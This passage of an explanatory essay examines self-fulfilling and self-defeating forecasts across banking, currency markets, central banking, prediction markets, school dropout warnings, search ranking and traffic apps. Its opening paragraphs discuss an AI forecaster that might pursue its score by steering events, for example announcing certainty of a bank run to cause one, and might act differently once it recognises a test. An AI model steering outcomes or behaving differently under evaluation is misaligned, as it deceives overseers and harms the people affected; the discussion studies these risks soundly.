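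The argument also covers only harms that need this kind of coordination. A single forecast can start a bank run, so protection against that depends on the guardrail, which relies on the Predictor's own estimates of harm.

### What training on past events leaves undetermined

Oesterheld and colleagues warn that a model may pursue a different objective on new questions even if its training rewarded the right behaviour. Training on past events is especially uninformative about which objective a model has learned, because under a proper scoring rule, an honest forecaster and one that would do anything to maximise its score give the same answers about events they cannot affect. After deployment at the bank, the honest forecaster might announce 0.1 while the other announced 1.

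This uncertainty is also a reason to doubt confident predictions of steering. A model trained to be accurate about the past does not necessarily have accuracy as a goal, and it may have no tendency to manipulate events that it never had a chance to influence. Whether it settles on stable forecasts or steers outcomes depends on how it generalises, which the formula for the gradient doesn't determine.

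The designers of the Scientist AI hope to learn more from the model's explanations. The Predictor would state each intermediate step of its reasoning in ordinary language and give that statement a probability, so that an auditor could look for signs of a hidden aim. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* acknowledges that the model could still hold beliefs that it never puts into words. The design is also incomplete, because the paper lists requirements for converting raw text into suitable training data but provides no finished method. Its guarantees of accuracy assume very large amounts of data and computation.

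The paper suggests creating small artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. Developers could reserve some of these for testing. If they programmed an artificial bank with a known response function, a forecast near 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 would indicate that the model was reporting a fixed point, and a forecast of 1 would suggest that it was maximising its score. But a model that recognised the test might behave differently with a real bank, and the paper cites evidence that some AI systems can already tell when people are evaluating them.

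## Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts in markets

A market price is also a forecast that people act on. A bank's share price reflects what traders expect the bank to be worth, and depositors, lenders and regulators who see the price may respond in ways that change that worth. According to one influential theory, market prices become self-consistent forecasts on their own, because anyone who spots an inconsistent one can profit from it.

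### Rational expectations as a fixed point

In *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, Muth (1961) proposed that firms' expectations are, on average, the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory. In the wheat example from 1954, growers who expected a price of 240 dollars would have received 180. Someone who knew this could profit by speculating, running a farm or selling forecasts to the growers. These opportunities disappear only when the growers expect 200, the fixed point that Grunberg and Modigliani's economist would have announced. In Muth's theory, the growers already expect 200, so announcing it has no substantial effect unless the economist has inside information. Bad weather, for example, could still move the actual price away from 200, and individual growers may be wrong as long as their errors are not strongly correlated.

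Muth compared this theory with the cobweb model, in which farmers expect the latest price to continue. In that model, expectations and outcomes lie on opposite sides of the equilibrium price, as in the repeated corrections described earlier. But surveys of firms showed that expectations usually moved in the same direction as outcomes, although they understated the changes. Muth also noted that hog price cycles were too long to fit the model.

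Econlib describes the theory of efficient stock markets as one of the earliest applications of rational expectations. If investors have already used all the available information, changes in share prices should be unpredictable after adjusting for dividends and discounting.

In Muth's wheat market, only one price forecast can come true, because the actual price falls smoothly as the expected price rises. Other markets may have several such forecasts or none.

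### Attacks that succeed if traders expect them to

In 1996 the economist Maurice Obstfeld gave a simple example of a currency market with several equilibria. A central bank keeps its currency at a fixed exchange rate and has foreign reserves worth 10. Two traders each hold 6 units of the currency, and selling costs a trader 1. If only one sells, the reserves cover the sale, the fixed rate holds and the seller loses 1. If both sell, they exhaust the reserves, and each gets foreign currency worth 5. The central bank then has to abandon the fixed rate, foreign currency rises in value by half, and each trader gains 2.5 − 1 = 1.5.

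Each trader should therefore sell if the other will sell and hold if the other will hold. Either a forecast that the exchange rate will survive or a forecast that it will collapse can come true. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed in 1983 that bank runs have the same structure, because depositors who expect others to withdraw have a reason to withdraw first.

Obstfeld's game also has an equilibrium in which each trader independently sells with probability 0.4, since selling then earns 0.4 × 1.5 − 0.6 × 1 = 0 on average. This equilibrium is fragile because if either trader thought the other was slightly more likely to sell, selling would become the better choice.

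Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin argued in 1998 that multiple equilibria may result from assuming that traders know too much about one another. In their model, each trader has a slightly different private estimate of the economy's strength, and nobody can be sure what the others think. The model then has only one equilibrium, in which traders attack the currency if the economy is weaker than a certain level. A public signal, such as a published forecast, can bring back the multiple equilibria if it is precise enough, because everyone knows that everyone else has seen it.

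Learning from prices can also make errors self-fulfilling when there is no attack to coordinate. *When Learning From Prices Leads to Mistakes*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes a feedback loop in which people treat random price movements as information and act on them. Their actions then change the economy in ways that seem to confirm the original movement.

### Random signals that come true

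Suppose Obstfeld's two traders both watch for sunspots, which have no direct effect on the currency, and each expects the other to sell if any appear. Each then does best by selling on days with sunspots and holding on other days. If sunspots appear on 30 per cent of days, the exchange rate collapses with probability 0.3, and a forecast of 30 per cent made before anyone looks at the sun is correct.

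In *Do Sunspots Matter?* (1983), David Cass and Karl Shell showed that sunspots can affect an economy even if everyone has rational expectations, for example when some people enter the market only after the sunspots appear and so can't insure against them. In their model, sunspots would have no effect if everyone could trade a complete set of insurance contracts in advance. Diamond and Dybvig suggested that a bank run might begin with a sunspot or a gloomy government forecast.

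A forecaster who picks one of several fixed points at random creates a sunspot equilibrium. The draw contains no information about the bank, but all the depositors can infer from it what the others are about to believe. A public draw always leads the two traders to do the same thing, but independent draws do not. If each trader independently sells with probability 0.4, both sell only 16 per cent of the time, and one sells alone, at a loss, 48 per cent of the time.

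John Duffy and Eric Fisher produced sunspot equilibria in a laboratory in 2005. Their experimental market had a high-price and a low-price equilibrium, and they made random announcements unrelated to the value of the goods. Prices often followed announcements that the forecast was high or low, but announcements of sunshine or rain did not coordinate the traders. The effect was more reliable when traders submitted their bids all at once than when they could watch others' bids during trading. A random signal therefore needs a meaning that people expect others to understand, as an announcement worded as a forecast does.

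### When a low price brings a rescue

Forecasts in markets can also be self-defeating. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) gives the example of a company whose managers respond to a low sales forecast with extra marketing and discounts. If these work, sales exceed the forecast.

A market price causes more difficulty than an internal sales forecast, because traders lose money if they ignore how others react to the price. Suppose a bank is worth 95 without help, a government rescue would add 10, and the government rescues the bank if its price is below 100. If the price is below 100, the bank will be rescued and is worth 105, so traders will pay more. If the price is 100 or more, there is no rescue and the bank is worth only 95, so no price matches the bank's value.

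Birchler and Facchinetti (2007), in *Self-Destroying Prophecies?*, describe the same paradox for bank debt. If supervisors announce that they will recapitalise any bank that has to pay five percentage points more than the government to borrow, and recapitalisation always makes the bank safe, no investor will demand such a high premium. The trigger is then never reached, and the bank may fail without help. Birchler and Facchinetti cite some evidence that investors do anticipate official help. A 2001 study by Robert DeYoung and colleagues found that the borrowing premiums of troubled banks fell after unexpectedly bad inspections, apparently because investors expected supervisors to intervene.

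If the government's action instead reduced the bank's value, more than one price could match the bank's value after the government responds. Suppose a bank is worth 105, but the government will close it if its price falls below 100, and closure would reduce its value by 10. Prices of 105 and 95 both meet this condition, so traders can cause a healthy bank to close by expecting it to.

*Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) studies a government that has no fixed trigger and does whatever seems best after seeing the price. Traders know what the bank is worth without help, but the government has only a rough estimate. Suppose the government rescues every bank worth less than 100. A bank worth 95 then trades at 105 because traders expect the rescue, but a healthy bank worth 105 trades at the same price, so the government can't tell them apart from the price alone.

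The outcome depends on how good the government's own estimate is. If a rescue always adds 10, Bond and colleagues' results imply the following:

- If the estimate is never wrong by as much as 5, the government can distinguish the two banks, and an equilibrium exists in which it rescues the right ones.
- If the error can be close to 5, there may also be equilibria with too many rescues when the government watches share prices, or too few when it watches the price of debt. Watching both prices removes these extra equilibria.
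- If the error can exceed 5, no equilibrium exists.

Letting the government randomise does not help in the last case. The proof is simplest if the government knows only the price. If two banks of different health had the same price, the government would have to give them the same chance of a rescue. The healthier bank would then be worth more, so its price would be higher. Banks of different health must therefore have different prices. But then the government can infer what each bank is worth from its price and rescues exactly those worth less than 100, which gives the banks worth 95 and 105 the same price. Bond and colleagues interpret this contradiction as a breakdown of trade, in which dealers refuse to quote prices for some banks because they would lose money.

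### A rescue lottery

A lottery can work if the government commits to its odds in advance. Suppose the chance of a rescue is 1 at a price of 95 or less, 0 at a price of 105 or more, and falls evenly in between. The following calculation is a simple derivation that assumes traders are risk-neutral, meaning that they value a lottery at its average, and know what the bank is worth without help. If that worth is v and the price is P, then

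P = v + 10 × (105 − P)/10, so P = (v + 105)/2.

A bank worth 95 without a rescue therefore trades at 100 and has an even chance of being rescued, which makes it worth 95 + 5 = 100 on average. Anyone who sees the price P can also work out the bank's worth without a rescue, which is 2P − 105.

| Worth without help | Price | Chance of a rescue | Government's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 95 | 100% | Rescue |
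| 90 | 97.5 | 75% | Rescue |
| 95 | 100 | 50% | Rescue |
| 100 | 102.5 | 25% | Indifferent |
| 105 | 105 | 0% | No rescue |

As in the threshold example, the forecast is correct only on average. After the draw, the bank is worth either 95 or 105. If traders dislike risk, they will pay less than 100 for the bank, but the gradual rule still gives a consistent price.

The drawback is that the government has to leave some weak banks without help and rescue some that don't need it, even though it can work out exactly what each bank is worth from its price. When a bank trades at 100, the government knows it is worth only 95 and would prefer to rescue it with certainty. If traders expect the government to give in, the lottery stops working, just as a decision market does when experts don't believe that the manager will hire at random.

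The government can reduce these mistakes by making the chance of a rescue fall more steeply. If it falls from 1 to 0 between prices of 99.5 and 100.5, only banks worth between 89.5 and 100.5 face an uncertain rescue, a range of 11 instead of 20. But the price then rises by only 1 when the bank's worth rises by 11, so a pricing error of 0.1 would put the government's estimate of that worth off by 1.1, compared with 0.2 under the gentler rule. The range can approach 10, but the price would become useless if it reached 10. This agrees with Bond and colleagues' theorem that a government committed to a rule based on one price must depart from its preferred policy over a range at least as large as the effect of the rescue.

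Valenzuela-Stookey and Poggi (2021), in *Market-Based Mechanisms*, reach a similar conclusion about such rules. In one of their examples, an international lender sets the size of an emergency loan according to the price of a country's bonds. They also require that traders cannot change the loan much by moving the price slightly, and that there is only one equilibrium. Together, these requirements imply that the price must rise with the true strength of the economy. When the lender's ideal policy would break this condition, the best alternative reduces the loan rapidly but continuously as the price rises. The lender then lends too little to some countries that need help and too much to some that don't. In the bank example, the government could divide its mistakes in this way by centring a steep rule on a price of 105 instead of 100.

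Their lender does not need a lottery because it can vary the size of the loan. A government could likewise give the bank worth 95 a guaranteed payment of 5 instead of a 50 per cent chance of 10, and the price would still be 100. Birchler and Facchinetti make the same point with an example in which supervisors halve the probability of failure they infer. If investors put the probability at 3 per cent, supervisors infer that it would be 6 per cent without help and reduce it to 3, as investors expected. Randomising is useful mainly when the action is all-or-nothing, such as a takeover of the bank.

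A gradual rule needs more care when the government's action is harmful. Suppose the chance of closure for the bank worth 105, which loses 10 if it is closed, falls from 1 at a price of 95 to 0 at 105. Every price in that range is then consistent. For only one price to be consistent, the chance has to fall over a range wider than 10. If it falls from 1 at 90 to 0 at 110, the only consistent price is 100. A rescue rule with no jumps has only one consistent price, however steep the rule is.

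Even when a consistent price exists, traders need a reason to trade on their information. Bond and Goldstein (2011), in *Government intervention and information aggregation by prices*, model risk-averse traders who each know a little about a company. When the government uses its own information to help companies in trouble, it reduces the risk of trading, so traders trade more on what they know. If it relies more on the price, they lose some of this protection and trade less, which makes the price less informative. Bond and Goldstein therefore argue that for moderate corrective actions the government should commit to giving prices less weight than would seem best once it has seen them.

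### Central banks that target forecasts

Central banks have a similar problem when they use private forecasts of inflation. *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (Bernanke and Woodford, 1997) showed that if a central bank tries to keep these forecasts exactly on target, a rational expectations equilibrium typically does not exist.

Suppose a central bank's inflation target is 2 per cent, and inflation would be either 3 or 5 per cent without a change in policy. Forecasters know which, but the bank doesn't. If the bank always hit its target, forecasters would predict 2 per cent in both cases, and the bank could not tell from their forecasts whether to lower inflation by one point or by three.

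The central bank can preserve the information by tolerating some inflation above the target. If it lowers inflation by one point for every point by which the forecast exceeds 2 per cent, the consistent forecasts are 2.5 and 3.5 per cent. If it lowers inflation by 99 points per point instead, they are 2.01 and 2.03 per cent. Inflation is then almost on target, but misreading a forecast by 0.01 percentage points changes policy by about one percentage point. Bernanke and Woodford, using a much richer model, also warn that policies close to strict targeting are likely to have undesirable properties, and that looser rules based on forecasts are prone to multiple equilibria.

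Bernanke and Woodford conclude that a central bank needs its own model of the economy. Woolsey (2011), in *Bernanke and Woodford on Targeting the Forecast*, points out that they would still let the bank put private forecasts of economic shocks into that model. This avoids the circularity, because a forecast of an oil supply disruption, for example, stays informative even if policy will offset the disruption's effect on inflation. Woolsey objects that Bernanke and Woodford assume all forecasters know the one true model. In practice forecasters disagree, and Woolsey thinks central banks should make some adjustment even for private forecasts they believe are wrong.

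### The El Farol problem

The randomness can sometimes come from the crowd instead of the forecaster. In 1994 the economist W. Brian Arthur described 100 people who decide each week whether to go to the El Farol bar in Santa Fe. They enjoy the evening only if fewer than about 60 people go. A forecast that everyone believes can therefore prove itself wrong, because they all go if it predicts a quiet bar and all stay home if it predicts a packed one.

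If each of the 100 people instead goes with probability 0.6, independently, average attendance is 60, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 5, so a public forecast of 60 would usually be nearly right. Using a single public lottery with the same odds to decide for everyone would be much worse, because attendance would be either 100 or 0. A shared draw helps currency traders because they want to act alike, but people who want to avoid a crowd need separate draws.

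Arthur simulated customers who each had several simple rules for predicting attendance, such as repeating last week's figure or averaging the last four, and used whichever had recently been most accurate. Attendance kept fluctuating but averaged about 60. The rules contained no deliberate randomness, but the customers' predictions differed enough to have an effect similar to tossing coins.

In experiments by James Sundali, Amnon Rapoport and Darryl Seale in 1995, groups of 20 people chose whether to enter markets of various capacities. The number who entered followed the capacity closely, but individuals did not seem to randomise as the mixed equilibrium requires. This suggests that a forecast of how many people will enter can be accurate even when the theory behind it is wrong about how individuals choose.

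### Forecasting markets in the laboratory

Cars Hommes and co-authors have tested more directly whether people find the fixed point. In an experiment published in 2009 by Peter Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, groups of six people forecast a price for 50 rounds and earned more for accurate forecasts. They did not know the formula that turned their average forecast, F, into the actual price. Apart from small random shocks, it was one of the following:

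- With negative feedback, as in a market where producers supply more when they expect a higher price, the price was (20/21)(123 − F).
- With positive feedback, as in a market where investors buy more when they expect a higher price, the price was (20/21)(F + 3).

The fixed point is 60 in both cases, and the response is equally strong, with a slope of about −0.95 under negative feedback and +0.95 under positive feedback. If people had repeated the last price as their forecast, both markets would have approached 60 equally slowly. Instead, the groups with negative feedback reached 60 within a few rounds and stayed close to it. With positive feedback, people quickly agreed with one another, but in most groups the price drifted in slow waves above and below 60.

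The formulas help to explain the difference. If the average forecast is 50, the price is about 69.5 with negative feedback and about 50.5 with positive feedback. Forecasters in the negative-feedback market miss by 19.5 and have to rethink, while those in the positive-feedback market miss by only 0.5 and seem to be forecasting well. Although the positive-feedback market has only one fixed point, every forecast in it comes close to fulfilling itself.

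The strength of the feedback also matters. Joep Sonnemans and Jan Tuinstra found in 2010 that prices settled quickly when they reduced the positive slope to about 0.67. In an experiment published in 2008, Hommes and colleagues used strong positive feedback and allowed forecasts of up to 1,000. Some groups produced bubbles in which the price rose to more than ten times the fixed point of 60.

These results support Muth's theory for markets like the one he described, in which higher expected prices lead to more supply. They are evidence against it for asset markets, where people extrapolate trends and their extrapolations largely come true. They also suggest that self-defeating forecasts are easier to correct than self-fulfilling ones, provided the outcome doesn't jump in response to a small change in the forecast.

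### A formula that changed option prices

An economic theory can influence prices much as a forecast can. *How and Why Theories Matter* (2009) argues that a theory can become self-fulfilling if people know about it and can act on it, and if its supporters can reshape institutions to fit it. The best-known candidate for such a theory is the Black–Scholes formula, published in 1973. It calculates the price of an option, a contract giving the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price.

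The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo traced the history of the Black-Scholes option-pricing formula in 2003. When the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened in 1973, market prices often differed from the formula's by 30 to 40 per cent. Fischer Black sold sheets of calculated prices, which traders used on the trading floor to look for options that seemed too cheap or too expensive. By the late 1970s, the typical difference was about 2 per cent. MacKenzie and Millo concluded that the formula succeeded partly because traders used it and partly because the market changed to fit its assumptions, for instance because trading became cheaper.

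The better fit doesn't by itself prove that the formula was self-fulfilling, because traders would also have removed the mispricing by using a formula that was right from the start. The fit worsened after the crash of October 1987, and since then options that protect against a large fall in share prices have generally cost more than the formula implies. MacKenzie argues that use of the theory, having first made the formula more accurate, may then have made it less accurate by contributing to the crash. Many funds had adopted portfolio insurance, a strategy derived from option theory that required them to sell shares as prices fell. Their selling may have helped to cause the kind of sudden fall that the formula treats as practically impossible.

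### Prediction markets that affect events

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if a particular event happens, so the price of a contract that pays 1 is a forecast of the event's probability. Bond and colleagues show that a market in contracts that pay 1 if there is a rescue could solve the government's problem with ambiguous bank prices. If the bank's price is 105, a contract price of 1 would mean that traders expect a rescue and the bank is worth 95 without one, while a contract price of 0 would mean that the bank is worth 105 without a rescue. The government could then rescue the right banks from these two prices alone, provided everyone could verify whether a rescue had taken place.

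This solution assumes that traders only predict the event, but they may also be able to cause it, or the market may prompt someone watching it to do so. At the end of an earnings call in October 2025, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase read out a list of words, including "blockchain" and "Web3", because people had bet on whether anyone would say them.

Others have tried to change the record of an event. In November 2025, a map published by the Institute for the Study of War briefly showed a Russian advance in the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad, shortly before a bet that depended on the map was settled. The institute later said the edit was unauthorised. In March 2026, a journalist at the *Times of Israel* reported receiving threats from people who wanted him to rewrite an article about an Iranian missile strike so they could win a bet on Polymarket, a large prediction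 market.

In all these cases, a few people controlled the outcome or the record of it. These cases do not show that prices can change the result of an election, where millions of people would have to react. But somebody who wanted to test this could probably move the price. In *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?*, Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi (2025) made random trades in 817 markets and could still detect the effects on prices 60 days later, although they had partly faded. Markets with more traders and more trading were harder to manipulate.

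Shared AI forecasts could move prices even if nobody intends to manipulate them. In Muth's argument, individual traders can be wrong because their errors mostly cancel out. If many traders used the same AI system, they would make the same errors at the same time, and in a market with positive feedback those errors would push the price towards the forecast and make it look accurate.

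## How real audiences respond and what they see

In the laboratory markets, the price changed smoothly with people's forecasts because the experimenters had chosen a smooth formula. Nobody chooses such a formula for a school or a search engine, so researchers have to measure whether a small change in the forecast can make the response jump. They also need to know whether people see the forecast that was drawn or only the probabilities, because people respond differently to each.

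### A cut-off in Wisconsin schools

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran the Dropout Early Warning System, which estimated each middle-school student's chance of graduating from high school on time. Twice a year, schools received a list that labelled each student green, yellow or red, for low, moderate or high risk, according to Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin's racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023). For most students, a score below about 0.755 meant high risk and one above about 0.815 meant low risk. The department recommended that schools attend to the high-risk students first.

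In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) used these cut-offs to estimate the effect of the labels. Students just above and just below a cut-off are nearly alike, so a sudden difference in their graduation rates probably comes from the label and any help it brought. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. The comparison covered students within 0.01 of a cut-off, in the about two-thirds of districts that logged on to the system at least once a year.

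| Change of label | Students | Change in graduation rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |

Both estimates are in the direction expected of a self-defeating warning, but both intervals include zero. Farina and Perdomo cite the study as showing a jump, but it does not establish one. The labels may have had little effect because schools did not know what to do with them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the department never prescribed how schools should act on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what help students received.

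Even if a jump of 4.8 points were real, most students could still get a correct forecast. Suppose the high-risk label raises every student's chance by that amount. A student with a 60 per cent chance without the label can get a forecast of 64.8 per cent, which still triggers the label and is therefore correct. A student with a 90 per cent chance gets a correct forecast of 90 per cent and no label. Only students whose unlabelled chance is less than 4.8 points below the cut-off have no correct forecast. For them, the better choice between a forecast just below the cut-off and one just above it is wrong by at most 2.4 points.

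The system's ordinary errors were much larger. Among students who graduated at a rate of 80 per cent, White students had scores of around 0.35 and non-White students closer to 0.6. The department would have gained far more accuracy by correcting the scores than by randomising them.

Assigning the high-risk label by lottery near the cut-off would have measured its effect more precisely. If a random half of those 1,888 students had received the label, and about 83 per cent of the students had graduated, as in the moderate-risk group, the margin of error would have been about 3.4 points instead of 6.8. That is small enough to distinguish an effect of 4.8 points from zero.

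### The order of search results

A search engine scores pages for relevance and lists the highest first. If two pages have almost equal scores, a tiny change in either score can swap their order, and their clicks may change abruptly.

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured this effect with a browser extension. Before each search page appeared, the extension randomly left it unchanged, swapped two of the top three results, or hid advertisements or shopping boxes. Over five months, 85 participants made 45,625 usable clicks, nearly all on Google.

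The result that Google had ranked first received 43 per cent of clicks when it was shown first, 24 per cent when shown second and about 16 per cent when shown third. The researchers recruited the participants personally, so the exact figures may not hold for everyone, but the random assignment makes it clear that position caused the difference.

This jump tends to make the engine's predictions self-fulfilling. If the engine predicts that a page will be popular, it ranks the page higher, which brings more clicks. Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average, so each order came close to confirming itself. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that all the orders they tested were close to performatively stable, at least compared with other orders that treat all users alike. The engine can therefore choose from several nearly consistent orders and doesn't have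 to randomise to get one.

Random swaps can still help a search engine rank results. Google's top result received more clicks in first place than the second or third result did when the extension moved it there. This suggests that Google's order suited users better than the alternatives did, a comparison the engine could not have made from clicks on a single order.

Farina and Perdomo use both studies as evidence that real responses jump. The search study shows a large jump, but it doesn't remove the fixed points. The Wisconsin system could have had a jump that removes them, but the data are too noisy to confirm it. Neither study found an audience for which no single forecast was correct.

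### The number drawn or the odds behind it

Suppose the bridge forecaster again announces 0.50 or 0.52 with equal probability. If commuters hear only the number drawn, the bridge jams on half the mornings and the lottery is nearly stable, as before.

If commuters know only the odds, they go by the average, 0.51, and stay at home every morning. The stability gap then rises from about 0.01 to 0.26.

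If commuters know the odds and also hear the number drawn, the result depends on how they interpret that number. They might believe it, as in the first case, or dismiss it as noise and go by the average, as in the second. They might also learn from experience that a jam follows every 0.50. A commuter who wants a clear road should then stay at home after 0.50 and drive after 0.52. But if everyone does this, the jams will follow 0.52 instead, and the best choice will reverse.

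Commuters' behaviour can settle if each tosses a private coin, weighted so that the bridge jams half the time whichever number is announced. But a single forecast of 1/2 would then be correct, so the forecaster's lottery itself creates a balance only while commuters treat the announced number as the true chance of a jam.

The main theories make different assumptions about what people see:

- Stable mixtures require people to react to the model drawn. This is reasonable when a counsellor sees a student's label, but less so when loan applicants have to prepare before the bank draws its model. Applicants who know that one model penalises open accounts and another rewards savings may adjust for both. Their records could then differ from any that the bank collected while it used one model at a time, and the guarantee would not cover them.
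- The hidden lottery used for calibration allows people to know the odds but not the draw. If the draw leaks out before they act, the guarantee fails.
- Programs that use a reflective oracle can know the odds but must not see the draw behind another program's move. If Odd could see Even's draw in Matching Pennies, Odd would always win.

### Random signals for drivers

Traffic engineers have studied a different kind of randomised forecast, in which each driver gets a separate random draw. If an app reports that one of two roads is faster, all its users may take that road and clog it, then all switch to the other the next day. *Signalling and obfuscation for congestion control* (Mareček, Shorten and Yu, 2014) calls this flapping and proposes adding noise to the reported travel times to prevent it.

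In their main example, the travel time on road A is 1.2 + x, where x is the share of drivers who take it. The travel time on road B is

1 + 1/(22(0.08 + x)),

which falls as more drivers choose A. The average travel time is lowest when a fifth of drivers take A. Every day, the app sends each driver the previous day's times with independent random errors, and the driver takes the road that appears faster. The reports are correct on average, but different drivers receive different ones.

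Let σ be the standard deviation of the error in the reported difference in travel time between the roads. If yesterday's times were A and B, a driver takes road A with probability Φ((B − A)/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. After a day on which a fifth of drivers took A, the times are 1.40 and 1.16. With σ = 0.3, about 21 per cent will take A the next day, which is almost ideal.

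However, this balance is unstable. In a large population, a small departure from it grows by about half and switches sides each day, like the repeated corrections on the bridge. Stronger noise (σ = 0.6) makes the departures shrink. In a simulation with 40 drivers, Mareček and colleagues found that traffic settled close to the best division at this setting, while other settings led to flapping or a poorer division. The table gives averages for a large population, calculated from their formulas.

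| Situation | Share on road A | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | Everyone and no one, on alternate days | 1.88 |
| Separate noise for each driver, σ = 0.6 | 28% | 1.22 |
| Both roads equally fast | 8% | 1.28 |
| Best possible division | 20% | 1.21 |

Like the customers of the El Farol bar, drivers each need a forecast with its own random error, because a shared error would still send them all down the same road. A roadside sign shows every driver the same information, so Mareček and colleagues also considered publishing one random range of travel times for each road. If the ranges are 0.5 to 1.5 for road A and 0.8 to 1.3 for road B, drivers who judge a road by its shortest time choose A and those who judge it by its longest time choose B, which splits the traffic.

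In *r-Extreme Signalling for Congestion Control*, Mareček, Shorten and Yu (2014) then removed the randomness. They proposed publishing the shortest and longest recent travel times on each road, partly because they thought the public might not accept randomisation, though they did not base this on a survey. They simulated 360,600 drivers on a standard 76-segment model of the Sioux Falls road network. Publishing ranges reduced total travel time compared with publishing single numbers when the simulation capped delays on overloaded roads. Without the cap, a few enormous delays dominated the totals and the results were mixed.

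Parking has the same problem. In one strategy simulated in *Reducing Street Parking Search Time via Smart Assignment Strategies* (2025), every app user sees all the free spaces and heads for the nearest, so several drivers may race for one space. In *Delay-Tolerant Stochastic Algorithms for Parking Space Assignment*, Schlote, King and colleagues (2014) use random assignment to spread drivers out, and support the method with preliminary simulations. The app could instead calculate an assignment that gives each driver a different space, without a lottery. Drivers would have to follow its instructions, though, and it could not control those who don't use it.

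The evidence for these traffic and parking schemes comes from mathematics and simulations, in which drivers follow rules the researchers wrote. Mareček and colleagues list as an open question how far real people react to such signals. The search experiment shows that random changes to what people see can strongly affect real behaviour. In the laboratory, traders also followed random announcements worded as forecasts. But those announcements made the traders act alike, and a traffic signal has to make drivers act differently from one another.

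### Unequal treatment and lost trust

With σ = 0.6, the journey takes 1.48 on road A and 1.13 on road B. Two drivers making the same trip may therefore receive different reports, and one will take about 30 per cent longer. If the app draws new errors every day, each driver takes the slow road about 28 per cent of the time, so the delays even out among drivers. But students go through school only once, and a student who misses out on help because of an unlucky draw may never get another chance.

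A driver who keeps a record will also notice that road B is faster every day, whatever the app reports, and may start to ignore the app. If enough drivers do this, traffic could settle where both roads are equally fast, with an average travel time of 1.28. That would preserve about nine-tenths of the improvement over flapping. The other tenth depends on the app misleading some drivers into taking a slower road. But if the drivers who stop trusting the app all react to yesterday's traffic in the same way, flapping could return.

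In schools, the alternative to a lottery is often a cut-off, which also treats similar students differently. The Wisconsin system's estimated margin of error was about 0.03 for most students, so there was little basis for ranking a score of 0.754 below one of 0.756. A lottery would give such students equal chances. But a cut-off gives two students with identical records the same label, which the school can explain by pointing to the record. With a lottery, the school would have to tell one family that their child had lost a draw. A lottery between neighbouring scores would also not reduce the much larger gap between the scores of White and non-White students with the same actual risk.

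The label itself can discourage students. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), two Black students from Wisconsin describe the words "high risk" as demotivating and recall that many students were surprised to learn of the system. If students saw their labels, some might give up, which would offset the benefit of any help. The response measured when mainly school staff see the labels may therefore change once students see them too.

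Perdomo and colleagues suggest directing help to whole schools and districts instead, which avoids labelling individuals. They compared the 11 per cent of students ranked most at risk by a full model with the 11 per cent chosen using only information about schools and communities. The graduation rates were 61 and 68 per cent respectively, so both methods selected students with plenty of room to improve. The simpler method treats classmates alike, but it can miss struggling students in successful districts.

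People may not notice a lottery if its effects are small. In an early test of the search extension, participants gave no sign of noticing the swapped results. But the European Commission had to stop an experiment on Bing after a week because users were sensitive to the drop in quality. A lottery at a cut-off may be hard to detect from the forecasts, since 0.754 and 0.756 look almost the same. But parents will notice if one student gets a tutor and a classmate with the same grades does not.
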